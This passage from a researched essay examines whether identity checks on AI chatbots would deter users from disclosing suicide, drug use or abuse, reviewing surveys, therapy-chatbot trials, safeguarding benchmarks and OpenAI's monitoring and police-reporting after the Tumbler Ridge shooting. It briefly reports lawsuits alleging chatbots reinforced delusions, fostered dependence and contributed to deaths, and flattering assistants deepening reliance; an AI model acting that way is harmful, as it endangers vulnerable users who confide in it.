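| Contact details (in the US, phone number) | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Health or medical information | 20.9% | 70.0% |
| Religion (in the UK, religion or politics) | 16.6% | 18.7% |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% | 18.7% |

People in both countries were more protective of details that identify them than of most of their secrets. Two-thirds of the UK users would not share contact details at all, but only a fifth said the same about their medical history. An identity check requires identifying details, including a name and a photograph, and 69.7 per cent of the UK users were not at all willing to share personal photos with a chatbot. They might or might not feel differently about giving a photo to a separate firm that checks documents.

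The two surveys' results differ sharply only on health. Malki and colleagues told people to assume the information was relevant to their task, while Gumusel and colleagues didn't specify a task. This difference probably matters most for health, since nobody can get advice on a symptom without mentioning it. Neither survey's list included suicidal thoughts, violence or crime.

Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, asked a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a condition, such as anaemia or an eating disorder, and turning to a chatbot after seeing a doctor or psychologist. Each person read one scenario about a more sensitive condition and one about a less sensitive one. Willingness to share personal information averaged 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5 and did not differ reliably between physical and psychological conditions or between more and less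 sensitive ones.

Perceived benefits mattered more than perceived risks. In a model with both, willingness rose by 0.46 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived benefit and fell by 0.18 for each standard deviation of perceived risk. An identity check adds risk without reducing the benefit, so these results suggest it would have a small effect. But the risk score averaged ten different worries, so a high score may not reflect a worry about being identified. The scenarios were also mild, since everyone in them had already told a professional and no one had broken the law.

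Heavier users can feel safe from a chatbot's judgment and still be wary of the company behind it. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used companion chatbots, most often Replika. One said it was easier to confide in Replika because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Yet many of the 15 knew that a company held their conversations and were selective about what they shared. One man talked about relationships, secrets and sex, but kept back his deepest secrets and described what he shared as "medium range".

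### Why concern and conduct differ

People often say they care about privacy and then do little to protect it, which researchers call the privacy paradox. The American users rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 2.18 out of 5 but still used chatbots. In the UK, 27.0 per cent of users had removed sensitive information from a prompt, and 7.1 per cent had opted out of letting the company train its models on their conversations. Few had signed up with an anonymous email address or a false name, although most were unwilling to share contact details.

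Part of the explanation is that the benefit is immediate but the harm is uncertain. Someone with chest pain at two in the morning gets an answer within seconds, while a leak might happen in three years or never. Some people also don't know their options. Fewer than a third of the UK users had heard that they could opt out of training. Others have given up, and Malki and colleagues describe a cynicism about privacy that looks like indifference.

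What people are thinking about as they type also matters. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students do office tasks on a copy of ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers, and the students did not know that the research was about privacy. In the first session, eight of them showed no sign of considering privacy.

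In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details. It highlighted the details and let the student remove, blur or replace them. Of the nine who tried to send such details, three used the panel to disguise everything it had flagged, five disguised some of it, and one sent everything unchanged. After seeing the panel once, four students also began removing details by hand before pressing send.

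The panel was both a reminder and a convenient tool, so either could have caused the change. The students also always got the panel in the second session, when they had more practice, and the personal details were not really their own. Even so, the group had ignored privacy for an hour and began to protect it as soon as a reminder appeared on the screen.

The students mostly protected only what the panel flagged. By design, the panel did not flag items such as bank account numbers. Several students noticed some of these or suspected that the panel had missed something, but only one went looking for them. A passport request would draw a user's attention to his identity, which he can't delete from his message, so if he still wants to protect himself, he has to leave out the problem.

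Chatbot users sound more cautious than they are, but the soldiers in the US brigade seem to have hidden more than they admitted to hiding. Survey answers about whether people would still confide in ChatGPT after showing a passport could therefore overstate or understate how much they would hold back.

### Whether a document adds anything

Many of the people in OpenAI's estimate wrote about suicide from accounts that could already be traced to them. Since they disclosed anyway, one could object that a passport would give the company little information it couldn't already find. The survey of veterans supports this objection, because men whose names were already on file reported sexual abuse about as often when the questionnaire had a visible code as when it was fully anonymous.

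The objection depends on what users believe, and a simple model makes this clearer. Suppose a man will write about his drinking if

b > t × h

where b is what the help is worth to him, h is the harm he would suffer if the wrong person found out, and t is the chance he sees of that happening. Say that b is 10 and h is 40. He will write as long as he puts the chance below one in four. With an email address and an invented nickname, he might put it at one in ten. If showing his passport raises his estimate to one in two, he stops.

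A second man has the same h but values the help at 30 because his marriage depends on it, so he writes with or without identity checks. A third values it at 3 and was not writing even before the checks. Identity checks change the behaviour of people whose ratio of b to h lies between their old and new estimates of t. If users already believe their accounts identify them, the two estimates are close and few people fall between them. The 1.2 million people who write to ChatGPT about suicide have shown that they accept the present risk as they see it, but not that they would accept a higher one.

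In the UK survey, 93.4 per cent of respondents thought it possible that the authorities could obtain someone's chats and use them as evidence, but only 46.4 per cent had heard of this before. Similarly, 91.0 per cent thought it possible that staff at the company could read chats, and 39.8 per cent had heard of it. For many users, t is low because nothing has brought these possibilities to their attention, and a passport request could do so, as the survey did.

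But when the survey did raise the possibility of the authorities reading chats, more than half of the users said they were slightly concerned or not at all concerned. About 29 per cent chose one of the two highest levels of concern. Most people have done nothing that would interest the police, so for them h is close to zero whatever happens to t. Bischof and colleagues also found that trying to make survey respondents feel watched had no effect on their answers. The reminder probably matters mainly to a minority, but that minority includes many of the people with violent impulses, illegal habits or a custody case.

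An identity document gives the provider a verified name, so it can find the user without another company's help. The user also can't plausibly deny that the account is theirs, as they could if they had signed up with an invented nickname.

The earlier guess that an identity check would prevent between a quarter and two-thirds of the relevant disclosures looks too high for subscribers who already assume the company knows who they are, because it came mostly from comparisons between named forms and truly anonymous ones. It fits people with no account or an invented name better. The effect of an identity reminder at sign-up may also fade after a few weeks of ordinary conversation, but a reminder that appears just after a user has mentioned suicide may still have an effect.

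### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to identify themselves to a chatbot. In the closest one, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people talked to a chatbot on two days, once about feelings and once about facts. The chatbot presented itself either as a companion that remembered past conversations or as a stranger each time.

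When the conversation about feelings came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion. When the factual conversation came first, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more. Some participants said the stranger gave them a sense of anonymity, while the companion could seem intrusive before they had got to know it. This suggests that being recognisable to a chatbot matters most at the start. However, a chatbot can remember people without knowing their names, and people who feel more comfortable don't necessarily disclose more.

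In *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg varied anonymity in descriptions of hypothetical studies. Each of 157 people read 12 descriptions of studies in which participants would talk to a chatbot, and said whether they would take part. They were more willing if the researchers would anonymise the data, and less willing if the researchers would keep it for longer or give more people access. They were also more willing if the conversations would be used to train models, which is surprising given common complaints about privacy. Because the study measured willingness to join, it is a better guide to who might leave without starting a conversation than to what the others would leave out of theirs. Comparing 12 descriptions in a row also draws attention to differences that a user who sees one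 sign-up page might miss.

A provider could settle most of this with a trial. It would randomly divide adult users into four groups:

| What the user has to do | What comparing it with the row above would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | (starting point) |
| Set up a login safeguard that takes as long as a document check | The effect of the inconvenience |
| Show a document to an outside firm, which tells the provider only that the user is an adult | The effect of showing a document |
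| Show a document and let the provider see the name | The effect of the provider knowing the name |

Half of each group would also see a notice explaining when the company passes conversations to the police. The Army studies suggest that identifying people reduces their candour more when they expect someone to act on their answers, and comparing the two halves would test whether the same is true with a chatbot.

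The provider would have to count disclosures per person assigned to each group, including people who left when asked to verify their identity. Software without access to the group assignments would do the counting. Outside researchers would then invite everyone, including those who left, to take an anonymous survey about what they had withheld and whether they had told another assistant instead.

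The trial would have to be large. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15 per cent a week, it would need about 16,000 users per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of two-thirds at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 146,000 to detect a fall of a quarter. False positives would increase the number needed. In the example above, where 70 of every 150 flags were mistakes, a true fall of a quarter would reduce the flags only from 150 to 130, because the mistakes would continue. The trial would then need roughly 550,000 users per group, which OpenAI has, unlike a university. Counting over a month instead of a week would reduce the number of users needed.

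The trial might stop a suicidal person from asking for help. Users should therefore be able to refuse the check and keep chatting, as they can with OpenAI's age check in most places, and they should see crisis numbers before the request. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial early. Allowing refusal would weaken the test, since a compulsory check may drive away more people than an optional one. Telling users exactly what the trial was about would also weaken it, because the explanation would remind them that they could be traced. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues dealt with this by revealing their purpose only afterwards, which is easier to justify with students handling invented documents than with people in distress.

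Researchers without a provider's help could run a smaller version in which they know the truth beforehand, as the Dutch team did with benefit fraud. They could recruit patients who had told a clinic about their drug use and agreed to share their records with the researchers. Each patient would then ask a chatbot for health advice, with or without first showing an identity document. If 40 per cent mentioned their drug use without the check and 30 per cent with it, about 350 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. These patients would already have told someone about their drug use, so the result would probably understate the effect on people who never have.

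New York's law will provide a weaker test from 1 January 2027. Providers could compare how disclosure changes in New York after that date with how it changes in neighbouring states. But the law requires a check of age, not identity. It also limits how an assistant can use what people have previously said about their mental health, which could itself lead New Yorkers to confide less.

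## Whether telling an AI assistant about a problem helps the user

If New Yorkers confide less from January, they are worse off only if confiding in an assistant would have helped them. Many users think it does. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey for the charity Mental Health UK in which 37 per cent of 2,000 British adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these users, 66 per cent found it beneficial and 20 per cent said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11 per cent said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9 per cent said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

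People can't know how they would have felt without the chatbot, though, and no survey can reach those who died. Randomised trials solve the first problem but mostly not the second, because researchers tend to exclude suicidal people.

### How a conversation could help

A conversation could help by giving the user advice, relief, a referral or practice at telling someone. Advice depends most directly on what the user reveals. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a trial in which people used chatbots to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. They did no better than a control group using more traditional tools, partly because the chatbots' answers changed dramatically with small details, such as whether a headache had developed "suddenly". A man who asks about chest pain but doesn't mention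 that he has taken cocaine could get the wrong advice for the same reason.

Putting a problem into words may also be a relief, whatever the assistant replies. The assistant may refer the user to a crisis line or a clinician, but this helps only if someone is available. Peart and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1.7 million people in England were on mental health waiting lists in 2025. In a survey of more than 14,000 patients, 42 per cent said they had got worse while waiting.

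Finally, telling an AI assistant could be a first step towards telling a person. In interviews with 21 women who had experienced domestic abuse, some said they had told a friend or relative at a moment they chose, and others only after someone noticed something was wrong and asked. An assistant could also ask. But a bad reply could lead the user to stop looking for help, as other women did after a doctor was dismissive or judgmental.

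### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

Trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list roughly measure what someone would lose by giving up on AI assistants altogether. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 American adults to a waiting list or to Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four and eight weeks, symptoms of all three conditions had fallen more in the Therabot group.

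According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent in people who used Therabot, though some of them would have improved anyway. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. Most people who confide in an assistant at home do so without this supervision.

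The advantage tends to disappear when the control group gets something to do. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) compared an app from their company, Limbic, with a digital workbook that taught the same exercises to people with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Among the 540 participants, the app group opened their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their symptoms improved no more.

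A chatbot for pregnant women and new parents showed no clear benefit over a monthly children's book in a trial of 400 Americans from ethnic minorities (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher. That rules out all but a small average benefit. However, people did not need to be depressed or anxious to take part, so many had little room to improve.

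Pooled results suggest that chatbots have a small effect on depression. A meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, found a reduction of 0.21 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random chatbot user would be less depressed than a random member of the control group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbots had no effect. A stricter statistical method widened the confidence interval to include zero, and 14 of the trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* puts the effect on depression at 0.40 standard deviations, based on ten studies. Neither analysis found a reliable effect on anxiety.

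An average like this can combine people who benefit a lot with people who don't benefit at all. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, a company involved in the research. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, but 57.2 per cent of the participants were in a group that did not respond. The study had no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused the improvement.

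### Trials of general assistants

Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with a therapy app and with no treatment in 147 adults over three weeks. Compared with no treatment, depression on the main scale fell by 0.44 standard deviations more with ChatGPT and 0.47 more with the therapy app. Neither did reliably better than no treatment on a second depression scale, or on anxiety or well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their self-ratings.

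The two chatbots' results were almost identical. If that holds more widely, a mildly depressed person who switches assistants because of an identity check may lose little.

A user may also keep talking to the assistant but choose a safer topic. Two large British trials come close to testing the effect of this, because everyone in them talked to a chatbot and researchers randomly assigned who would discuss personal matters. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about their hobbies or about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later there was no difference, although about three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they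 had followed the chatbot's advice.

In the other trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. People assigned to emotional and personal topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those assigned to British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The first group was no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that it missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

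These results count against the idea that confiding is a relief in itself. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the researchers chose the topic, and being told to discuss your feelings every weekday is different from opening ChatGPT at midnight because you can't stop thinking about your divorce. Both trials also used models that are now old.

Luettgau and colleagues found some evidence that giving a chatbot more detail helps. For some participants, they gave the chatbot personal information, including the participants' answers to questions about their problem. These participants were slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7 against 73.6 per cent) and reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose chatbot had less information. They still did no better than people who had talked about hobbies. The information was fairly ordinary, so the experiment can't show how much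 an assistant's advice improves when it is told about an addiction or a violent husband.

The people most likely to hold back after an identity check are largely missing from these trials. McFadyen and colleagues excluded heavy drinkers, people who used drugs more than weekly, and anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. Luettgau and colleagues chose to study a single short conversation in the general population, not among people in crisis. An average benefit close to zero among the participants does not mean that someone who is suicidal loses nothing by keeping quiet.

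### Whether assistants notice a user in danger

For someone in danger, the assistant's reply may matter more than any gradual effect on symptoms. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in simulated conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse. Another model scored the replies against a standard the researchers had developed with clinicians, and its scores matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 per cent of the items compared.

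The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Many models therefore offered good support but didn't ask enough about the danger. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, and Claude Fable 5 was best on the two risk measures combined. Two of the researchers listed the company Kivira Health as their affiliation, and one of them has since moved to OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

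GPT-5.5 did far worse when the user only hinted at a problem. Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or spread over the conversation. Two mental health support workers decided how strongly a model should respond to each version, and they always expected at least a gentle suggestion to get support, and usually more.

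| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |

The 3 per cent for GPT-5.5 sounds worse than it is, because the model suggested support in 71 per cent of these conversations, but less firmly than the support workers wanted. A Claude model did the scoring, which could have favoured the other Claude models, but one of the researchers scored 80 replies herself and her scores closely matched the model's. The team ran the models without the instructions, safety filters and memory that companies add to their apps, so the apps may respond differently. Companion products may differ even more, because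 their makers often design them to keep people talking. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) points out this gap in crisis testing.

A user worried by an identity check may hint at a problem instead of staying silent. The man who was going to write that he had been thinking about killing himself might write that he has been sleeping badly. Peart and colleagues used almost the same remark as one of their mildest signs of depression. They also cite a test in which an older model, DeepSeek-R1, responded appropriately to 96.1 per cent of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9 per cent of implicit ones. If a passport request leads a user to hint at his problem, he may miss a referral that he would have got by stating it plainly, even though he never stopped using the assistant.

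Moving to another assistant could also harm him more than Kuta and colleagues' trial suggests. If he left Claude Sonnet 5 for DeepSeek V4, which is also free, the chance of an adequate response to scattered signs would fall from 59 to 6 per cent on these figures. But the tests end with the model's reply, so they don't measure how many real people would call the crisis line.

### Companions, dependence and the lawsuits

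Confiding in a chatbot is sometimes associated with feeling worse. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that the 11.8 per cent who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than the others. The gap was larger among people who were more willing to disclose personal information. More intensive use of chatbots in general, however, was associated with higher well-being.

Unhappy people may seek out a companion chatbot, or the chatbot may make them unhappy. Zhang and colleagues measured everything at a single point in time, so they can't tell which came first. But they found that people with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, which fits the first explanation. Cause and effect are similarly unclear in the trial with new parents, where those who used the chatbot more were also more anxious.

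Kirk and colleagues' trial is better evidence on cause, because they also randomly varied how friendly and personal the chatbot was. After a month, people with warm and cold chatbots had the same emotional health, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. So a warm manner doesn't seem to harm ordinary adults' mental health within a month. It did make some people more attached. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed signs of dependency, meaning that each week they grew sadder when the conversations ended and enjoyed them less.

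Attachment to an AI assistant could make users less likely to tell another person about a problem. Peart and colleagues describe a three-week experiment in which people with a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments in which flattering advice also weakened people's intentions to act considerately towards others. However, the effect may depend on the assistant's design. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of the well-being app Flourish in which loneliness fell faster among students who used the app than among those who didn't, and users' sense of belonging improved.

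The most serious allegations come from US lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, in which families and users claim that chatbots reinforced delusions, encouraged emotional dependence or contributed to deaths. The parents of a 16-year-old in California, apparently the boy Governor Hochul described, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

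A settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death. Over a million people a week write to ChatGPT about suicidal plans, so some of them will die even if the conversations help most of them. Cases where a chatbot talked someone out of suicide don't lead to lawsuits. The families who sue may still be right, because a product can help many people and still push a few towards suicide. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on such harms that listed 22 types but could not establish how often several of the main ones occur.

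If some conversations are harmful, an identity check that prevents them protects the user. This argument is strongest for children. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on a girl in Colorado who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Whatever part the chatbots played in her death, an effective age check could have kept her off services meant for adults without the company needing her name.

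For adults, an identity check is a poor way to prevent harm because it discourages people who fear being identified, whether or not the conversations are bad for them. Someone dependent on a chatbot has a strong reason to show a passport and continue, while someone with one embarrassing question about drugs has little reason to do so. A person with paranoid delusions might be an exception, since he may be unusually afraid of a passport request and unusually at risk from a chatbot that agrees with him. But the request could also strengthen his belief that someone is watching him.

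### Whom an identity check would turn away

People with nobody else to tell have the most at stake. If they lose an assistant, they may tell no one, so the trials that compared a chatbot with nothing are the better guide for them. People with close friends may talk to them instead, which could well be better. In the Mental Health UK survey, 24 per cent of chatbot users gave discomfort about discussing mental health with friends or family as a reason for using chatbots. Isolation might also make a person more likely to become dependent on an assistant, so an identity check could deprive some lonely users of their only source of help but help others break a bad habit.

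An identity check would shut some people out even if they trusted the company completely. Anthropic's check requires a physical identity document, which a homeless man may have lost and a migrant without legal status may never have had. A woman who wants to ask Claude whether her husband's behaviour is abuse may have a passport that he keeps locked away, and a promise of confidentiality would not help her. OpenAI's age check can be easier for such people to pass, because in some countries a selfie is enough.

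Other users have the right documents but fear the law where they live, such as people who use illegal drugs, gay people in countries that punish gay sex, and women seeking an abortion where it is a crime. Anthropic promises confidentiality except under valid legal process, and that exception is what puts these users at risk. HIV testing fell among people who inject drugs in some states with name reporting, which hints that these users might likewise avoid telling an AI assistant about their problems.

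People with sensitive problems may need accurate advice more than most. Someone asking which drugs are dangerous to mix has to say what he has taken, because the answer to a vague question could leave out the combination that would kill him.

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports on a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women who had few safe places to talk and whose difficulties included Taliban restrictions and domestic violence. One group used ordinary GPT-4, another used GPT-4 with instructions to listen with empathy, and a third was on a waiting list. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), another account of the trial, attributes the better outcomes to the supportive instructions rather than the model alone. The groups were small, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that what such a woman would lose by refusing to identify herself depends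 partly on how the company has instructed its assistant to behave.

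## What monitoring and incident records show about the worth of knowing who a user is

Identity checks that turn some people away could still be worthwhile if knowing the remaining users' names helps AI companies prevent killings and other crimes. Companies already scan conversations for signs of planned harm. Since a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI has published more about what it does when it finds such signs, and plaintiffs have made allegations in lawsuits about how its staff decide what to do.

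### From a flagged conversation to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software scans what users write and how they behave, and flags anything that may break the rules. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, because software can flag an alarming sentence that comes from a novel. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Investigators rate the risk against set criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

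| Step | What the company needs to know about the user |
|---|---|
| Flag a conversation | Only what the user wrote and did |
| Review it | The same, though earlier conversations help |
| End the chat, or pause or ban the account | Which account it is |
| Keep the person from coming back | Something that would reveal them behind a new account, such as a phone number, a device or a verified name |
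| Alert a parent or chosen contact | How to reach that contact |
| Report the user to the police | A name, or a lead such as an email or network address |
| Provide evidence for a court | A link between the account and a person that the other side can't easily dispute |

Knowing the user's name matters only from the fourth row on, and even there weaker identification than a passport, such as a network address, may be enough. But tracing a network address through an internet provider takes time, which the police may not have if someone intends to act that night, and it can fail if the user has hidden the address with a VPN.

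OpenAI handles suicide risk differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", according to Mother Jones (2026). When it described its police reports in April 2026, it again mentioned only harm to others. Under that policy, a man who tells ChatGPT he is thinking about killing himself is no more likely to get a visit from the police if he has shown his passport. OpenAI also said in April that it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact whom it could notify, which requires the contact's details but not the user's legal name.

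### The case for knowing the name

Anthropic writes in explaining its identity checks that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." It says the checks help prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. Knowing who a user is could help in several ways. A banned user can open another account with a new email address, but can't easily change their face and get a new passport. People may also behave better if they know that others can trace what they do. If a user is about to hurt someone, police can reach them sooner with a name and address. A company that is sure of a user's age can protect children, and a court can be surer who typed a threat.

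Identification could also help people whom the software has wrongly flagged. Anthropic's spokesman described its check as a way for users with flagged accounts to appeal. A company that knows who someone is might not ban him on suspicion alone. But Anthropic may still ban an account after verification, according to its help page, for example for repeatedly breaking its rules.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

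On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

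In a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company had not reported the account to police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold." She did not mention any difficulty identifying the user. She added that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it now, because its criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. If the change in criteria alone would have led to a report, then the earlier threshold prevented one, not uncertainty about who the user was.

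The families and survivors suing OpenAI also blame the decision. Brumfiel (2026), in *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, reported on the first seven lawsuits, filed in San Francisco in April. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, covered another thirty in September. The plaintiffs in the later suits allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations played any part. According to Global News, the plaintiffs also claim that the company feared setting a precedent that would oblige it to report every user its safety team thought was planning violence.

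An identity check would not have corrected OpenAI's mistake, whether it ignored a warning from its own staff, as the plaintiffs claim, or applied a rule that it now considers too strict, as the company says.

The best evidence in the records for identity verification is the second account that Van Rootselaar opened after the ban. OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public. O'Leary doesn't explain how, but OpenAI's records presumably contained her name or something that led to it. If OpenAI had checked her passport for both accounts, it could have matched them at once.

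It is less clear what a match would have achieved. If OpenAI had only banned the second account, she could have moved to another company's chatbot, where OpenAI could not have seen what she wrote. But investigators might have taken her more seriously, since a person who comes back after a ban for gun violence is more worrying than someone the software has flagged once. Nobody has published what she wrote on either account.

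The police already knew her name, too. Mother Jones reports that officers had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Police had also once taken guns from the house and later returned them, although she used other guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized against her will. OpenAI's reviewers probably knew none of this. A report naming her would have let the police combine her conversations with what they had on file, but a name offers this advantage only once a company decides to make a report. It is impossible to know whether the police would then have stopped her.

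### What changed afterwards

O'Leary made four commitments to the Canadian government. OpenAI would keep revising its criteria for reporting to police, set up a direct contact for Canadian police, refer users in distress to local help, and get better at detecting banned users who return. Only the last concerns identity, and she did not propose asking users for identity documents.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes more measures that OpenAI announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user fixates on violence or seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. None of these measures requires the user's legal name.

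Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws that require companies to report violent threats. Such laws would address the failure at Tumbler Ridge more directly than an identity check would, but would also lead to more mistaken reports. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have often mishandled the reports they get. A verified name would help officers find the right person, but they could not judge from it whether he is dangerous.

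### A ban that the company reversed

In a sworn statement, Doe (2026), a California woman suing under a pseudonym, says OpenAI gave a dangerous man his account back. She says the company deactivated it in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, upheld the ban at first, and reversed it a day later. She also says he had ChatGPT write psychological reports about her, which he sent to her friends and colleagues.

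Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that the man had a paid account, which OpenAI restored after a human review. The lawsuit states that police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe says she had already reported him to OpenAI. The company says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge then kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers.

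OpenAI was exchanging emails with this man about his ban and could charge him for his subscription. His passport would have added little to a decision that depended on how dangerous he was. But in her application for a court order, Doe (2026) also asked that OpenAI ensure he had not created new accounts. A company can't be sure of that if people can sign up with an invented name and a new email address.

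Her worry is realistic. A threat assessment specialist, who judges whether people are likely to become violent, told Mother Jones that offenders often get around bans. In a recent case, an offender got around a ban, used a chatbot to write threats quickly, and sent them from at least ten email accounts. Verification would make it harder for such a person to return to the same company, but not to switch to another.

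### How often OpenAI reports users

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries the reports went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so this is very roughly one report for every 4 million users over three months. Most people who write something dark will never be reported, but they cannot be sure of that.

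OpenAI says the reports are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to news of an arrest in Brazil. A 36-year-old farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put the arrest in June, so this report was not one of the 200.

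The case shows that a company can get a warning to police on another continent. ChatGPT does not routinely ask adults for identity documents, so ordinary account details were probably enough to find the farmer. A report can also have serious consequences for someone no court has convicted. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could affect how a court interprets his messages, and verifying his identity would not provide them.

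### When the police come to OpenAI

Police and courts also ask OpenAI for information about users. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives figures for the second half of 2025, and the company's *Trust & transparency* page gives newer ones.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
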